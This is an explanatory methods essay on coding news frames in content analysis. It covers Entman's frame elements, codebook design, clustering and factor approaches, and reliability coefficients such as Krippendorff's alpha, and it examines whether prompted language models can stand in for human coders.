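# Content analysis of news frames: what reliability and validity require before a model can replace human coders

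## What is a news frame, and how does coding one become measurement?

A news frame is a pattern of selection and emphasis in a text that promotes a particular problem definition, cause, moral judgement or remedy. Two reporters can cover the same council meeting accurately and still leave readers with different ideas of what is wrong and who should fix it. Communication researchers study such differences through content analysis, in which they systematically assign texts, or parts of texts, to defined categories so that they can count and compare them. For most of the method's history, trained people coded articles one by one with a codebook, the written rules for each category. Software now does much of this work, and the newest candidates are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Whether researchers should trust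 these models' codes depends on what a code has to measure.

### Entman's definition

The usual definition comes from Robert Entman, a political communication scholar who thought that his colleagues used the word far too casually. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, reduced framing to selection and salience, where salience means making a piece of information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer who frames an event picks out some aspects of it, gives them prominence, and thereby promotes one or more of four elements:

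- a problem definition: what someone or something is doing, and with what costs and benefits;
- a causal interpretation: which forces create the problem;
- a moral evaluation: a judgement on those forces and their effects;
- a treatment recommendation: a remedy, and usually a forecast of what it will achieve.

Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it highlighted certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

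This definition makes frames awkward to count. One sentence may carry several of the four elements while most of the sentences around it carry none, and an article's frame need not include all four. Omissions matter too. Entman observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because no word in an article marks such an omission, a coder can notice it only by knowing what else the article could have contained.

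Entman also criticised the content analysts of his time for counting positive and negative messages and inferring the dominant meaning from the totals, as if every message were equally prominent. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, still find researchers presenting a classification by theme as a measurement of frames.

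### One event, two headlines

Suppose a city council votes seven to four to close a riverside tent camp where 120 people live. One newspaper runs headline A, "Council to clear riverside camp after fires and needles alarm neighbours". Another runs headline B, "Council evicts 120 from riverside camp while shelters turn people away". Both are accurate. A coder using Entman's elements as categories might code them as follows.

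| Element | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Danger to the neighbours | People with nowhere to sleep |
| Cause | The camp | Too few shelter places |
| Moral judgement | None in so many words; "alarm" leans against the camp | "Evicts" leans against the council |
| Remedy | Clear the camp | None, unless the coder infers more shelter places |

The problem row is easy to code. The others require some inference, since headline A doesn't say that the camp's residents lit the fires, but most readers will assume they did. If the codebook allows only explicit statements, the moral judgement row is empty for both headlines. If it allows implications, coders will fill in the row and sometimes disagree. Many studies then reduce the rows to a yes-or-no variable. Headline A gets a 1 for a "public safety" frame and a 0 for a "housing shortage" frame, and headline B gets the reverse.

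### Kinds of frame

The two headlines differ in emphasis, because each contains facts missing from the other. Researchers call these emphasis frames and distinguish them from equivalence frames, which present the same information in logically equivalent ways, such as "seven of eleven councillors back closure" and "four of eleven councillors oppose closure". Entman retells a famous experiment on equivalence framing by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their subjects chose a response to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

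Some scholars would reserve the word "framing" for such effects. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that the broad use overlaps with neighbouring ideas such as agenda-setting (coverage making an issue seem important) and priming (coverage bringing certain considerations to mind). Brugman (2025) sets out this case and the replies to it in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. One reply is that logically equivalent statements can still convey different things, since a writer who chooses "four oppose" hints at their own sympathies. Another is that politicians and journalists seldom confine themselves to rewording a single fact. This second reply seems decisive for the study of news, because a method restricted to equivalence frames would have nothing to record about headlines A and B. "Frame" here therefore means an emphasis frame.

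De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, distinguishes issue-specific frames, which belong to one topic or event, from generic frames, which researchers can find across many. One study of the American budget deficit, for example, sorted the coverage into "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis", issue-specific labels of little use for any other story. The best-known generic list, by Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg, has five frames: conflict, human interest, responsibility, morality and economic consequences. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger scheme, used in the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of news articles labelled with 15 generic frames across three policy issues.

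Issue-specific frames such as public safety and housing shortage capture exactly what separates the two headlines, but researchers could not use them to compare coverage of the camp with coverage of a tax reform. Semetko and Valkenburg's generic responsibility frame, which covers responsibility for a cause or for a solution, would allow that comparison, but it arguably fits both headlines and so misses the difference. De Vreese quotes a complaint that scholars invent a new set of frames for every study. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, nevertheless chose issue-specific frames for the American mpox epidemic of 2022 because they kept finding frames in the coverage that no generic list contained. For automation, labelled articles for a generic scheme can be reused across many projects, while an issue-specific scheme needs new labels each time.

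Slant in how news portrays a person, rather than an issue, is called person-targeting bias. For example, one outlet may write "freedom fighters" and another "terrorists" about the same people. Hamborg, Heinser and colleagues (2021), in *Newsalyze*, treat this bias as relative, so a researcher can see it only by comparing articles about the same event.

### From construct to statistic

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote one of the field's standard handbooks, gave content analysis the goal of "replicable and valid inferences from texts". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues that coding, on this view, is ordinary social-science measurement. The researcher starts with a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly, and chooses a precise definition of it. The researcher then chooses indicators, the observable features of a text that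 will count as signs of the construct. The codebook turns the indicators into rules, a coder applies the rules and records a code, and the researcher combines the codes into a statistic about outlets or periods.

For the tent camp, the construct is the public safety frame. Its indicators might be mentions of fire, needles or crime as effects of the camp on people outside it. Under the codebook, coders might read the headline and first paragraph and code 1 if they present the camp chiefly as a danger to outsiders, but not for a fire that harmed only residents. The codes are ones and zeros. The statistic might be the share of articles that carried the frame in spring, such as 40 percent in one paper and 25 percent in its rival.

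Researchers can easily go wrong when moving from a construct to its indicators. Koenig (2004), in *Reframing Frame Analysis*, describes two researchers who used word statistics to choose keywords for an "environmental protection" frame and got "any" and "major" along with "environmental". Koenig prefers to have an analyst read the texts and choose the keywords, but this exposes the study to the charge of "researcher fiat", that a frame exists only because an analyst decreed it. De Vreese cites requirements from Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson that help guard against this problem. A frame should have identifiable conceptual and linguistic features, occur commonly in journalism, be reliably distinguishable from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher.

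Now write what the coder recorded for a given article as

recorded code = true code + error.

If a frame is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, the error is +1 when the coder records a frame that is absent, −1 when the coder misses one that is present, and 0 otherwise. The recorded share of a newspaper's articles that use the frame equals the true share plus the average error. Misses and false alarms can cancel out in that average, but a comparison between newspapers is biased if the average error differs between them. Suppose a tabloid and a broadsheet both use the safety frame in 30 percent of their articles, but the tabloid's lurid vocabulary leads the coder to wrongly record the frame in another 10 percent of its articles. The study will then report a gap of ten percentage points between two newspapers that use the frame equally often.

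A frame is an interpretation, so its "true" code is the one careful coders would settle on if they applied the codebook properly, which makes truth relative to a codebook. Baden and colleagues reject the author's intention as the standard because content analysts often look for meanings that the author never considered or would deny. They also reject the audience's understanding of the article, since readers bring their own beliefs to it.

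Even this answer fails for some texts. While coding election forecasts, Baden and colleagues found a tweet by the politician Stacey Abrams saying that Donald Trump "will likely not win". A coder can correctly record this as either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. Other texts give too little information to settle the code, or carry several meanings at once. Baden and colleagues call the result valid disagreement, which recurs whoever does the coding because its source is in the text. More rules can force coders to agree, but the codes sometimes then describe the text's meaning less well. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving such cases open in the statistic. If 30 articles in 100 clearly have the frame, 60 clearly lack it and 10 could go either way, the share should be reported as between 30 and 40 percent.

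The whole process is judged on reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which coders working independently with the same codebook assign the same codes, and researchers usually express it with a coefficient that allows for agreement by chance. Validity is the degree to which the codes represent "the intended, and only the intended, concept" (the methodologist Kimberly Neuendorf, quoted by Kunjar and colleagues). A study can have one without the other. The rule "code 1 if the word 'fire' appears" would be perfectly reliable but would miss the needles and count an article about a new fire station. Asking coders for their overall impression may get closer to the concept, but their answers will vary more.

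### Automated coders

The simplest trainable coder is a word-based classifier such as Naïve Bayes. It learns from articles that people have already coded how often each word occurs with and without the frame. For a new article, it multiplies these word probabilities together and picks the more likely category, ignoring word order. Kunjar and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two statements about AI in schooling, one by people who are "supportive" of it and one by people who are "not supportive". The opposing statements contain the same words apart from "not".

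A fine-tuned transformer avoids this problem. Transformers such as BERT are neural networks that represent each word according to the words around it, so "supportive" is represented differently when it follows "not". They learn general patterns of a language from large amounts of unlabelled text, and the researcher then adjusts, or fine-tunes, them on labelled examples of the frame. Kunjar's team labelled 400 articles for fine-tuning, in addition to the 100 kept for testing.

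A prompted language model needs no labelled examples for training. The researcher puts the codebook and the article into a prompt, and the model generates the code as text. This resembles giving a codebook to a human coder, except that the prompt becomes part of the instrument. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) compares studies that used GPT-4 to find appeals to authority in online comments. The model found about 15% of the comments that people had marked when the prompt asked a separate yes-or-no question for each moral category, but it applied the authority code far too often when the prompt listed all the categories at once. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) therefore treats the combination of model version, prompt and sampling options as the coder, so changing any of them produces a different coder.

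When many people code the articles, each person's quirks affect a small share of the data, and different people's quirks may bias it in different directions. In all these designs, by contrast, a single model's quirks can affect every article in the collection. Baden and colleagues even say that misclassification by computational tools "is never unstructured".

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a model by comparing its codes with reference labels, which are human codes and are often called the gold standard. Suppose people and a model have both coded 200 articles about the camp for the public safety frame.

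| | Reference label: present | Reference label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's code: present | 30 | 20 |
| Model's code: absent | 10 | 140 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive codes that are right, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of articles with the frame in the reference labels that the model finds, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67. Kunjar and colleagues treat an F1 above 0.7 as a general sign of good performance, so this model falls just short. Accuracy would make the model look better than it is. The model agrees with the reference labels on 170 of the 200 articles, or 85 percent, but a coder who never recorded the frame would reach 80 percent.

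F1 can be the same whether a model overstates or understates how often a frame appears. The model in the table has 20 false alarms and 10 misses, so it codes the frame as present in 25 percent of articles when the reference share is 20 percent. With 10 false alarms and 20 misses, F1 would still be 0.67, but the model would code the frame as present in 20 percent of articles when the reference share was 25 percent.

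### What "standing in for" a coder could mean

The plainest meaning of replacing human coders is that the model gives the same codes as people would. Recent models do well on this test. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three people code texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the people agreed best, their average agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model but the oldest agreed with the people at between 0.47 and 0.64. The people were the paper's authors, doctoral students who had no training or practice round with the codebooks, and a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. The result also depends on whose codes the model is compared with. In Haman's test the best cheap models matched 97 to 99 percent of the reference labels, but the posts were synthetic and the labels came from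 three stronger models and were then checked by Haman.

A researcher who compares newspapers may care less about single codes than about reaching the same conclusion as human coders would. As a warning, Pita cites a study from another field in which Julian Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The errors varied with who was speaking for ten of the nineteen codes, and for one of those ten they were large enough on their own to reverse a finding. A less accurate coder could have done less harm if its errors had been spread evenly across the groups.

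The model might also stand in as an instrument with a known error. People would code a sample, and the researcher would use it to estimate the model's errors and correct the final statistic. Haman's review covers methods of this kind. The model does most of the reading, but human judgement remains the standard, so these methods work only as well as the human codes in the sample. Most published tests only compare a model's codes with human labels. They leave open in which of these senses, if any, automated frame detection can stand in for human coders, and what a researcher would have to check first.

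## How does a codebook turn a frame into something coders can record?

A codebook has to turn a frame into questions a coder can answer about a text, but researchers disagree about where those questions should come from. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, sorted earlier studies into five approaches, which overlap in practice.

| Approach | Procedure | Gain | Loss |
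|---|---|---|---|
| Hermeneutic | A scholar interprets a small set of texts in depth | Detail and cultural context | Another scholar might find other frames |
| Linguistic | The analyst records wording and structure, statement by statement | Thorough and systematic | Too laborious for large samples; no clear rule for combining features into a frame |
| Manual holistic | Researchers derive frames from some texts, then coders record each frame as a whole | Joins close reading with counting | Origin of the frames often unclear; coders may overlook new ones |
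| Computer-assisted | Software groups words, or applies rules that people wrote | Repeatable on large collections | Word groups may be mere topics |
| Deductive | Researchers take frames from the literature and coders look for them | Comparable across studies | Misses frames that nobody listed in advance |

Hermeneutic studies can be very thorough; one works through 31 articles about a Calvin Klein jeans campaign. But some authors report only that a frame "emerged from the analysis", so nobody else could repeat the search. Manual holistic studies often also fail to explain how they first identified their frames. Their coders must then judge each frame as an abstract whole, which Matthes and Kohring consider one of the major threats to reliability.

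Software has the opposite problem, because its results can be repeatable without capturing a frame. Miller and colleagues used a program to group words in press releases and news about the Republican presidential candidates of 1996, and got 28 frames. One was a "charity frame" made up of the words charity, charities, charitable and money. Anyone who runs the program again will get the same four words, but the list doesn't show what the problem is or who is to blame. Rare words can matter too, such as "Frankenstein" in coverage of biotechnology, because readers know what the name implies. That example dates from 2008, and a current language model would recognize the allusion. Shah and colleagues did better on 19,085 articles by having people write rules that combined words into ideas, and then comparing the program's codes with human ones.

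### Coding elements and clustering articles

In Matthes and Kohring's method, people read the texts and software searches for patterns in the codes. Coders record Entman's four elements as separate variables, not the frame itself. Matthes and Kohring demonstrated the method on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology, 100 from each year from 1992 to 2001, which two coders had already coded for an international project.

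1. Choose variables for each element. The problem was the article's topic and its most important actor. The cause was the actor who got credit for benefits or blame for risks, and the moral evaluation was the kind of benefit or risk. The old data had no variable for a remedy, so Matthes and Kohring used positive and negative judgements of biotechnology instead, assuming that a negative judgement implies a call to stop it.
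2. Simplify them. Matthes and Kohring merged 39 topics into nine and 41 actors into four, turned every category into a yes-or-no variable, and kept only those present in more than 5 percent of a period's articles. For 1992 to 1996 this left 27 variables.
3. Start with every article as its own cluster and keep merging clusters. Under Ward's method, a merger costs ab ÷ (a + b) × d², where a and b are the numbers of articles in the two clusters and d is the distance between their average codes. The software always makes the cheapest merger.
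4. Stop before a merger that makes the clusters much more mixed. Going from four clusters to three raised the measure of heterogeneity by 105, and going from three to two would have raised it by 210, so they kept three.
5. Read each cluster's averages and name it. Because the codes are ones and zeros, an average of 0.92 for business actors means that a business was the main actor in 92 percent of the cluster's articles.

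The analysis produced three clusters for 1992 to 1996. In Economic Prospect, businesses bring economic and medical benefits. Genetic Identity is about regulating techniques such as genetic fingerprinting. In Research Benefit, scientists announce breakthroughs. For 1997 to 2001, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the analysis produced six clusters. Matthes and Kohring recognised the earlier three among them and named the others Biomedical Prospects, Biomedical Research and Agri-Food. The Agri-Food cluster was mostly critical and appeared as genetically modified products reached the American market.

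Coders should agree more easily on single elements than on whole frames, because elements take less interpretation. In its first use, the codebook reached between .82 and .85 on Scott's pi, an agreement coefficient, for topics, actors, risks and benefits. In a later check on two articles with coders from 12 countries, agreement was .77 for topics and .78 for actors, but only .70 for positive and .68 for negative judgements, which take more interpretation. For the American data, average agreement was .80 on ten articles. These results are consistent with the prediction, but nobody coded the same articles for whole frames, so the gain in reliability hasn't been measured.

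### Do the elements group into frames?

Finding clusters is weak evidence that frames exist, because Ward's method would sort articles into clusters even if their codes were random. The clusters that Matthes and Kohring found in both periods are better evidence. They call the later Economic Prospect cluster "precisely the same" as the earlier one, although the averages look less stable than that.

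| Share of the cluster's articles | Economic Prospect, 1992–96 | Economic Prospect, 1997–2001 | Genetic Identity, 1992–96 | Genetic Identity, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic matches the cluster's name | 77% | 98% | 44% | 83% |
| Typical main actor (business; politicians) | 92% | 88% | 44% | 45% |
| That actor gets credit for benefits | 75% | 25% | 38% | 18% |
| Positive judgement | 71% | 55% | 58% | 37% |
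| Negative judgement | 37% | 18% | 50% | 13% |

In both clusters the topic became more dominant and the main actor hardly changed, while causes and judgements faded. Like Miller's word groups, a cluster based on topic and actor may be a subject of coverage rather than a way of framing one. Biomedical Research, the largest cluster of the later period, is even harder to defend because it lacks most of Entman's elements. It contains a quarter of the articles, mostly short ones, with no causal attributions and hardly any moral evaluations. Matthes and Kohring (2004) had a similar problem in *Die empirische Erfassung von Medien-Frames*, an earlier study of coverage in several countries. They found five clear clusters and a sixth, "diffuse general progress", that they struggled to describe.

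Other clusters look much more like frames. In Biomedical Prospects, every article credits businesses with benefits, 92 percent mention health benefits and 95 percent judge biotechnology positively. So elements do sometimes group together, but a researcher has to show this for each cluster. One control would be to shuffle each variable's values separately among the articles, which breaks any link between the variables, and see whether the resulting clusters look just as convincing.

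The clustering also leaves many decisions to the researcher, who picks the variables, merges the topics and sets the 5 percent cut-off. An element with many variables tends to weigh more, and 12 of the 27 variables for the first period recorded topics or actors. Even the number of clusters can be debatable. For the later period, heterogeneity rose by 40 when going from seven clusters to six, by 69 from six to five, and by 72 from five to four. These increases indicated the number of clusters less clearly than the doubling in the earlier data, so Matthes and Kohring also considered which solution was easiest to interpret. Their interpretations can oversimplify the data. They describe Economic Prospect as a frame without any discussion of risks, although businesses are blamed for risks in 31 percent of its early articles.

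A more basic objection is that a frame is more than the sum of its elements, so only a judgement of the whole article can identify it. Matthes and Kohring reply that researchers must make explicit anything else that signals a frame, because otherwise they cannot measure it.

### Scales of yes-or-no questions

In *Framing European Politics*, Semetko and Valkenburg (2000) worked deductively, taking five generic frames from earlier research and writing 20 yes-or-no questions, three to five per frame. For the conflict frame, coders recorded whether a story reflected disagreement, whether one side reproached another, whether it referred to two or more sides, and whether it referred to winners and losers. Four coders applied the questions to about 2,600 Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around the 1997 European summit in Amsterdam.

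A principal component analysis, which finds groups of variables that rise and fall together, then produced five groups that matched the five frames. Semetko and Valkenburg dropped two questions that fitted poorly, the one about winners and losers and one about whether a problem required urgent action. A story's score for a frame is the average of the remaining answers, so two yeses out of three on conflict give 0.67. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the answers within a scale go together and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.66 for economic consequences to 0.81 for conflict.

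Matthes and Kohring cautioned that coders' expectations could produce this confirmation. If coders know which questions belong to the economic frame, answering yes to one may make them more likely to answer yes to the others, which would make the answers correlate. The five groups also don't always reappear. Igartua and colleagues found six factors when they used the same frames in another study.

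Jumle (2026), in *Clash of the models*, needed labelled paragraphs to train classifiers for these frames, and cut the questions to one or two per frame to keep the labelling manageable. Shorter scales are less dependable. If the questions are about equally good, a scale of k questions has an alpha of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two questions. Semetko and Valkenburg's five human interest questions had an alpha of .69, which implies an r of about .31. Two such questions would have an alpha of only .47. Jumle's questions are broader than the originals, so the actual loss may be smaller, but a frame with a single question offers no second answer to compare it with.

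Broader questions can also change the construct. Semetko and Valkenburg reverse-scored their question about whether an individual or group was responsible, so a high score meant the story held the government responsible. Jumle's version accepts a politician, a party, the state or society. A text that blames one politician personally would lower the score on the original scale but count as a clear case of the frame for Jumle. Jumle's second responsibility question brings back the call for urgent action that Semetko and Valkenburg had dropped. For conflict, the original scale gives some points to a calm account of two sides, but Jumle requires a negative interaction.

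### Units, dominant frames and pilot rounds

The codebook must also specify the unit of coding, the piece of text that receives one set of codes. Most framing researchers code whole articles, perhaps because an article is easy to define. But Matthes and Kohring concede that one article can contain several frames, since the actors in a story promote rival views of it. Jumle chose paragraphs because single sentences contained too little to show a frame and whole documents contained several. On television, the pictures may carry a different frame from the words. Dan (2018), in *A Methodological Approach for Integrative Framing Analysis of Television News*, gives the example of newsreaders who called ISIS dangerous while propaganda footage showed cheerful young fighters.

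Coding small units, such as paragraphs, can make conclusions about whole articles less accurate. Suppose an article counts as carrying the public safety frame if any of its paragraphs does, and a coder wrongly records the frame in 5 percent of the paragraphs that lack it. If these mistakes are independent, an article of ten paragraphs that all lack the frame has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of being wrongly coded as carrying it, and this chance rises with the number of paragraphs.

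A paragraph can also contain two frames. Jumle's coder recorded only the dominant one, which gives a classifier a single label to learn but loses the other frame. A paragraph about the tent camp with a frightened neighbour and a full shelter would count for safety or housing, but not both, and coders may differ over which dominates. Semetko and Valkenburg's scales avoid this choice, because a story can score high on both conflict and responsibility. Matthes and Kohring's clustering puts each article in exactly one cluster, so each again gets only one frame. Under Jumle's rules, 68 percent of 2,959 paragraphs from web pages about two Swiss referendums had no frame at all. Only 14 had the morality frame, too few to train a classifier on.

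Coders learn to apply such rules by practising on trial texts and discussing their disagreements, as Jumle and a second coder did before each independently labelled 100 paragraphs as a test. In a pilot round on the tent camp, two coders might disagree about whether to record the safety frame when a police officer is hurt clearing the camp, because the codebook mentions danger to outsiders and neither is sure whether an officer counts as one. The team settles the question, adds a rule and recodes the earlier articles. It should then test agreement on articles that nobody has discussed. Halterman and Keith (2024) note in *Codebook LLMs* that if the codebook changes after coding has begun, coders need retraining and may have to redo finished work.

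### Frames that come from the coder

Coders trained on a list of frames tend to force articles into it, and the list itself may reflect how its author already saw the issue. Matthes and Kohring call the result "researcher frames", as opposed to media frames. Coders also develop schemata, or settled expectations about what coverage of the issue looks like. A study of several years of coverage may then show familiar frames rising and falling while coders overlook a new one.

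Coding by elements weakens this effect, because coders do not know which frame their answers will help to form. It can't remove the effect, since the researcher still writes the list of elements. If the codebook for the tent camp has no category for a lack of shelter places, cluster analysis will not produce a housing shortage frame.

### The codebook as a prompt

A language model also brings expectations to a text, from its training data. Unless the researcher arranges a pilot round, its coding depends entirely on the written rules, which may not be available. Most of the studies replicated for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had not published their codebooks, so the replication team reconstructed the rules from the research articles, using GPT-5.5 to help draft them. The team could not recover anything the original coders had settled in discussion but left out of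 the article.

Human coders and models also respond differently when a codebook leaves a term undefined. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a common scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A human coder given only the word "protest" would probably ask which definition applies. Halterman and Keith (2026) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that a model can return plausible labels without flagging that the concept is vague.

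Even a complete codebook helps only if the model follows it. To test this, Halterman and Keith took codebooks and human codes from three projects, on political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), American protests (8) and party manifestos (142). They designed seven tests and ran them with the Pakistani codebook on open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the four models did well on the easy tests, such as returning only valid labels and matching a definition copied from the codebook to its label. The harder tests altered the codebook or the text:

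- Reorder the categories. The codes should stay the same, but all four models changed some of them.
- Add a rule that a category does not apply to texts that mention elephants, and add a mention of elephants to the text. A model should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephants are present. The two models that took this test did poorly.
- Replace labels such as "riot" with "LABEL_1", or swap the labels among the definitions. A coder who follows the definitions should do as well as before, but both models did worse.

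In the published version of *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) hoped for an F1 above 0.7, but the better of their two models, given the full codebook, reached 0.57 on Pakistani violence, 0.65 on protests and about 0.2 on manifestos. They also tested Mistral-7B with parts of the Pakistani codebook removed. It scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with the labels alone, and 0.20 with labels and definitions, so adding definitions without examples or clarifications lowered the score. The same model also labelled a passage in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category. Further training on human-coded examples, the nearest equivalent to training a coder, raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistani data but only from 0.65 to 0.72 on protests. The Pakistani training set had 20,978 examples, far more than most framing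 projects could produce.

Definitions helped more in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), a study of political events. Its 15 categories depend on fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest, and ending one is a concession. Average F1 across four small open models rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. Yet listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21.2 percent of the codes in a subset of 312 texts. The models also scored low after the team swapped the labels, but that result is harder to interpret because some of the old names remained in the prompt and contradicted the new ones.

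Neither study coded frames, but "conflict" and "morality" are everyday words, as "protest" is, and a model could rely on their everyday meaning in the same way. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those a researcher would choose now, so their scores are a poor guide to current performance. The tests are easy to repeat on any new model, and several need no human codes. A stronger model may well follow the written rules more closely, but it can't supply a definition that the researcher never chose. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that such gaps biased the final estimates, and that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction was enough to remove the bias.

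## What does agreement between coders show, and what does it miss?

Two coders using the same codebook will still disagree about some articles, and how often they disagree is the usual evidence of whether the written rules work. The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of articles to which both coders give the same code. It is hard to interpret because coders can also agree by chance. Two people who tossed coins to code a yes-or-no frame would agree half the time, and chance agreement is much higher when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two coders sorting utterances, of which 95 percent are statements and 5 percent are requests for information. Coders who guessed in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the utterances, so 90 percent agreement is slightly less than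 guessing would produce.

### Alpha and kappa

Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if somebody shuffled all the codes and dealt them out to the articles again. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they do no better than the shuffle. For two coders and a yes-or-no frame, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces the formula to

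α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁),

where d is the number of articles on which the coders disagree, n is the number of codes (two per article), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "absent" and "present" codes from both coders together.

Suppose two people code 100 articles about the tent camp for the public safety frame. Both record it in 10 articles, neither records it in 80, and each records it alone in five, so they agree on 90 percent. Of their 200 codes, 30 are "present" and 170 are "absent", so alpha is 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (170 × 30), or 0.61. If both had recorded the frame in 45 articles and neither had in another 45, with the same ten disagreements, each code would occur 100 times and alpha would be 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (100 × 100), or 0.80.

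Cohen's kappa starts from agreement instead:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the first example each person records the frame in 15 articles, so Aₑ is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745, and kappa is also 0.61.

Alpha and kappa differ when one coder uses a category more than the other. Alpha pools the two coders' codes to estimate chance agreement, while kappa gives each coder a separate distribution. If all ten disagreements go the same way, so that one coder records the frame in 20 articles and the other in 10, alpha doesn't change. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.608 to 0.615, although one coder is now plainly applying a looser definition. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject kappa for this reason, since they regard systematic disagreement as evidence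 that the data are unreliable. The difference is usually small, and alpha's practical advantages may matter more. It works with any number of coders, with missing codes, and with ordered scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

### Rare frames

The coders in the two examples disagree equally often, but alpha is much lower for the rarer frame. The table extends the comparison to even rarer frames. Its last column gives AC1, an alternative coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

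| Both "present" | Both "absent" | Disagree | Agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

When nearly every code is "absent", two codes drawn at random will nearly always match. Chance alone would then produce few disagreements, so ten is a lot by comparison. The same pattern appears in how often the second coder confirms the first coder's "present" code, which is 90 percent of the time in the top row, two-thirds in the second, half in the third, and never in the last.

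The effect is large in real data. The three coders in the replication by Nakamura and colleagues agreed on 88 percent of texts about fiscal policy and 89 percent of texts about "Western dysfunction", but alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.39 for "Western dysfunction", where fewer than 14 percent of the codes were positive. The effect also appears in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), where three language models checked a set of answers against several treatment categories. For one category, all three marked nearly every answer "false", so percent agreement was high, but kappa was low because they marked different answers as the exceptions.

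Researchers have long disputed whether this is a flaw in alpha. Alpha is the standard coefficient in communication research and kappa in most other fields, but, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about both have multiplied since 2013. Critics can point to the case of two coders who each judge 95 percent of articles correctly, whether or not the frame is present, and who make their mistakes independently. If half the articles carry the frame, their alpha will be about 0.81. If one article in twenty carries it, their alpha will be about 0.45, though they are just as skilled. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, prefer coefficients that depend less on how common a category is, including one by Brennan and Prediger that treats all categories as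 equally likely by chance. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, explain that Gwet's coefficient assumes coders can agree by chance only on the hard cases.

Lacy and colleagues summarise Krippendorff's answers. He accepts that alpha can be more sensitive to rare cases than to common ones. But he argues that a variable that hardly varies may not be very important, and that high agreement with low alpha may mean the test sample had too few examples of the rare category to show whether coders can recognise it. Lacy and colleagues reply that rarity can itself be the finding, as in studies of how seldom old people and minorities appear on television.

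They are right about that, but it doesn't follow that alpha is wrong. Suppose the same skilled coders code 2,000 articles, of which 100 carry the frame. Each coder will find 95 of the 100 and wrongly record the frame in 95 others, so half of the "present" codes will be false. A researcher studying those articles would have good reason to distrust the data. Alpha measures the data, and equally skilled coders produce worse data when a frame is rare. The alternatives can also be high when two coders never agree that the frame is present. In the bottom row of the table, where this happens, AC1 is 0.89, its highest value in the table, and Brennan and Prediger's coefficient would be 0.80, as in every other row.

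Krippendorff's remedy is a stratified test sample, which deliberately includes enough articles from each category. Framing studies often need this. Jumle's morality frame, for example, was so rare that a random test of 100 paragraphs would probably contain no instances of it. But adding articles that contain a frame also raises alpha. The skilled coders' alpha would rise from 0.45 to 0.81 if half the test articles contained the frame. The higher figure is good evidence that they can recognise the frame, but it overstates the reliability of the codes for the whole collection unless the researcher weights the articles back to their true shares.

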